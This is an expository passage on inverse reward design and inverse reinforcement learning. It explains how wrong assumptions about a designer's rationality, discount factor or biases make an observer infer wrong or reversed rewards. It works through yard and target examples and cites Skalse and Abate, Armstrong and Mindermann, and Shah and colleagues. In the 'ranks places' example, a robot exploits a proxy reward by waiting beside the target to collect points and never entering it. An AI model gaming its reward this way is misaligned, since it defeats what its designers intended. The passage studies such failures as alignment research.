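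This works only if the observer considers smaller values. Suppose the observer considers only the original rows of the yard table. At β = 3, a designer who wants the grass spared should almost never choose the idle proxy, so a designer who chooses it 12% of the time looks indifferent. Each further choice multiplies the observer's odds that the designer is indifferent by a geometric average of 2.8, and the observer eventually becomes certain of it. Fixing the scale of the reward, as many experiments do, can therefore turn a harmless mistake about β into a serious one.

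Under every standard model, an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can infer the wrong reward. For example, suppose a person earns 90 points on reaching a bench, loses 10 for each further step spent there and loses 100 on leaving. If points at each step count 90% as much as points at the step before, these payments always cancel, so the person behaves as if there were no bench payments. An observer who thinks the figure is 95% will therefore infer the same reward for this person as for someone who really has no bench payments. But the payments don't cancel at 95%, so the two people's true rewards would lead to different behaviour at that rate. The observer must be wrong about at least one of them, and multiplying the bench payments by 1,000 makes the error larger. A similar argument applies to an observer who is wrong about how actions change the world.

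Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank policies in the same order, to 1, when one reverses the other's ranking. However small the error in the discount factor, the distance can reach 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the rewards.

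They also proved that no continuous model, including the softmax rule, guarantees that a small change in behaviour leads to a small change in the inferred reward. The yard example suggests how this can happen. Suppose β is 1 and a designer choosing only between the dirt and grass proxies values the dirt proxy 0.001 points more. The designer picks it 50.025% of the time, while a designer with the opposite preference picks it 49.975% of the time. An observer who mistakes one rate for the other, an error of 0.05 percentage points, will get the preference backwards. This mistake has almost no effect in the yard, where the designer barely prefers one proxy to the other, but the same inferred weights could matter a great deal in a deployment environment with far more grass.

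These results look much more pessimistic than those of Hong and colleagues, partly because the two teams measure error differently. Skalse and Abate object to squared distance because it can be large between a reward and its double, which rank all policies the same way, and small between a tiny reward and its negative, which rank them in reverse. Hong and colleagues also bound the average error under smoothness conditions, while Skalse and Abate look for the worst case. The average is the better guide when designers' errors are unrelated to the observer's blind spots, but one proxy isn't enough to check that the conditions for it hold.

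Several of these results apply only loosely to proxies. An observer normally sees one proxy or a few, not the exact frequencies that would emerge if the designer kept choosing forever, so a wrong β still matters. The bench argument is weaker here because inverse reward design usually considers only objectives built from a few features, such as time and grass, which may be unable to represent bench payments. Skalse and Abate agree that such restrictions can remove the problem. But an observer of proxies also has to know how the designer expected the robot to respond to each one, and the hungry-agent experiment showed how much that response can change with the discount factor.

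### Telling what people want from how they err

All these results start from a definite model of how people make mistakes. An observer might hope to learn the mistakes and the objective together from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is impossible without further assumptions. The argument runs as follows:

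1. A person's behaviour comes from a reward function and a *planner*, the process that turns the reward function into behaviour, biases included. The observer sees neither.
2. Suppose the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. For any reward function, some planner produces exactly that behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward and always does what the person does. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.
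3. The observer might prefer the simplest explanation, meaning the planner and reward function that the shortest computer program can describe.
4. Some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves that way. In another, the person wants to take exactly the actions they take. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these add almost nothing to it.
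5. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. A person who wants wealth and pursues it sensibly acts just like one who wants poverty and always chooses the worst way to get it. The second description is only slightly longer than the first.
6. The explanation that people would accept is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies.
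7. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd explanations, and the observer needs some assumption that behaviour cannot supply.

The second step is a theorem with a one-line proof. The fourth and fifth assume a reasonable programming language, in which short programs can perform operations such as reversing a sign. The sixth is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with examples such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, and seems to do so more for chocolate than for wine. The argument is troubling even without the sixth step, because the fifth already implies that the observer cannot tell a reward from its opposite.

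The softmax rule has a small version of this problem. Changing the signs of both β and every true value leaves all the probabilities the same, so a designer who wants the grass spared and has β = 1 is indistinguishable from one who wants it crushed and has β = −1. Noisy-rational models exclude the second designer by assuming β is positive.

The argument holds even when the observer knows all of a person's behaviour, so it applies at least as strongly to a proxy, which is only one choice. Asking designers what they meant helps in practice, but the observer then needs a model of how people answer questions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even the order of the questions can change how people judge their own values.

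The habits that Xing studied cause the same problem. At β = 1, a designer who prefers the dirt proxy by one point chooses it over the grass proxy 73% of the time. So does a designer who prefers the grass proxy by one point but whose habit of writing dirt proxies adds two points to the dirt proxy's score.

### Assumptions that make the problem solvable

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People often agree when they judge one another's aims and mistakes, so they must share assumptions about which aims are reasonable and which mistakes are likely. A machine could use such assumptions too. Choosing a programming language because the sensible explanation is short in it would still rely on an assumption, which would be built into the language.

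Economists routinely add assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that makes the reward exactly recoverable, namely that the observer knows some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. In the yard, this would be like knowing that standing still is worth nothing. The assumption fixes the zero point of the reward scale, but the observer still needs the right model of how the person chooses.

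Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. In their example, a student allows a month for a two-week paper and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes the student's mistakes are random cannot tell that students usually underestimate how long work takes. An observer who assumes the wrong bias may do worse and conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

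Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the observer knows the person's objective in some of the tasks or that the person is close to rational. They trained a neural network to predict behaviour from a map and a reward function, then used it to find the reward function that best explained new behaviour. They tested this on 12 kinds of simulated people, including short-sighted and overconfident ones, who moved around small grids. The table shows the average share of the highest possible reward that a robot earned by following the inferred reward.

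| What the observer assumed | Share of the highest possible reward |
|---|---|
| Objectives known in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| No known objectives, but people close to rational | about 85% |
| People follow the softmax rule | 79.7% |
| People make no mistakes | 67.0% |
| No known objectives and no assumption of rationality | about 0% |

The last row is the result one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Without some assumption about objectives or rationality, the network learned nothing useful about what people wanted, even from 8,000 examples.

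Learning the planner also gave worse results in some cases. With simulated people who made no mistakes, an exact planning method recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with about 87% for the neural network. The exact method also beat the network on all five kinds of biased people who made no random slips, although it ignored their biases. It did very badly with some people who did slip at random, recovering only 9% in the worst cases. Shah and colleagues concluded that observers should combine learning from data with what psychologists already know about biases. Better networks might change how the two methods compare, and the experiments involved no real people.

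Researchers can in principle learn designers' biases, because they can give designers a known objective, which satisfies the first of the two further assumptions. But the 30 experts in the hungry-agent experiment produced only about 120 reward functions in total, far fewer than 7,000. With so little data, estimating the strength of one suspected bias makes more sense than learning a whole planner.

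### A designer who ranks places

Suppose a designer wants a robot to reach a target, and a run ends only when it arrives. The designer writes the reward by scoring how good it is to be on each square: 1 at the target, 0.3 on the squares next to it and 0 everywhere else. Most of the experts in the hungry-agent experiment thought about rewards this way. The ranking is sensible, but the robot can earn 0.3 on every step by waiting next to the target, so it never enters the target.

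An observer who sees this reward considers two objectives. Most designers want the robot to reach the target, but one in 20 wants it to stand guard beside the target. Each designer values the behaviour they want at 3 and the other at 0. For simplicity, the observer assumes the designer chose between a proxy that makes the robot go in and one that makes it wait.

| What the observer believes about designers | Probability that this one wants a guard |
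|---|---|
| Nothing yet (before seeing the proxy) | 0.05 |
| They slip at random, with β = 1 | 0.51 |
| They slip at random, with β = 3 | 0.998 |
| Half rank places, and the rest slip at random with β = 1 | 0.09 |

If the last row describes designers correctly, an observer who expects only random slips is badly wrong, and the error grows as the observer believes designers to be more reliable. Measuring β would reduce the error. Designers who want arrival choose the waiting proxy 52% of the time, so the best-fitting β is about zero, and an observer who used that value would ignore the proxy and stay at 0.05.

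With enough proxies from these designers, the observer who assumes β = 1 would wrongly become certain that they want guards. Skalse and Abate's condition requires the best option to be the most common choice, and here the waiting proxy is slightly more common. If only 40% of designers ranked places, the waiting proxy would make up 43% of choices, and the observer would eventually reach the right answer.

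An observer who knows about the habit can learn more by reading the scores the designer assigned. A designer who ranks places and wants a guard would give the highest score to the squares next to the target. This designer gave it to the target itself, which lowers the probability that the designer wants a guard to just under 0.05. The proxy is now weak evidence for the true objective, although the robot's behaviour under the proxy is evidence against it.

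*Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a known bias reveals more about a person's preferences than rational behaviour would. A rational person walks away from a dangerous hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, so an observer learns nothing about which reward they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference, but only to an observer who knows about the bias.

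### Pooled choices and other choice models

Recent work, mostly on training language models from people's comparisons, has found more ways for a softmax model to get preferences backwards. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) studies developers fitting one reward to people who want different things. Suppose 75 people in 100 prefer the dirt path by 1 point and the other 25 prefer the grass by 10 points. On average, the group prefers the grass by 1.75 points. But at β = 1 the dirt path wins 55% of comparisons, so a single softmax model fitted to them gives it the higher reward. The same could happen to an observer who pools proxies from a team with mixed aims, though not to one who interprets a single designer's choice.

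*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs another reversal, using four answers in two groups. No Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences between the answers, because the log odds of the comparisons do not add up as the model requires. The log odds favour one group on average, but the best-fitting model gives the other group the higher average reward. The example does not show how often such reversals occur.

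One response is to stop assuming a particular curve, such as the logistic, for how a gap in reward becomes a choice probability. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) does this, following methods that economists have developed since the 1970s. An early one, Charles Manski's maximum score method, needs a lot of data because its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of choices. Halving the error takes eight times as many choices. The method also requires people to choose the better option more often than not, which the designers who rank places don't do.

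Some designers learn by trial and error. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a learner of this kind, whose average performance approaches that of the best choice. From the learner's behaviour, an observer can in general infer only which action it prefers in each state, not how it ranks the rest. Assuming softmax choice restores a limit on the error in the whole reward, but a perfect softmax chooser has to know the exact value of every option, and a designer still learning how a robot responds to rewards doesn't know these values.

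When the model of the designer is wrong, the posterior can still narrow around the wrong answer, so the observer may get no warning. If the observer who assumes β = 1 sees three waiting proxies in a row and treats them as independent, the probability that the designer wants a guard rises from 0.51 to 0.955 and then to 0.998. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) infers a range of possible rewards from a language model's answers, using a Bradley–Terry model with a fixed β. It adds the data in rounds and treats a narrowing posterior as a sign that ambiguity is falling, and a widening one as a possible sign of conflicting data or a wrong model. Bou and colleagues also run a stronger check by training a language model on the inferred reward and comparing it with one trained on the true reward. An observer of a real designer can't run this check because they don't know the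 true reward.
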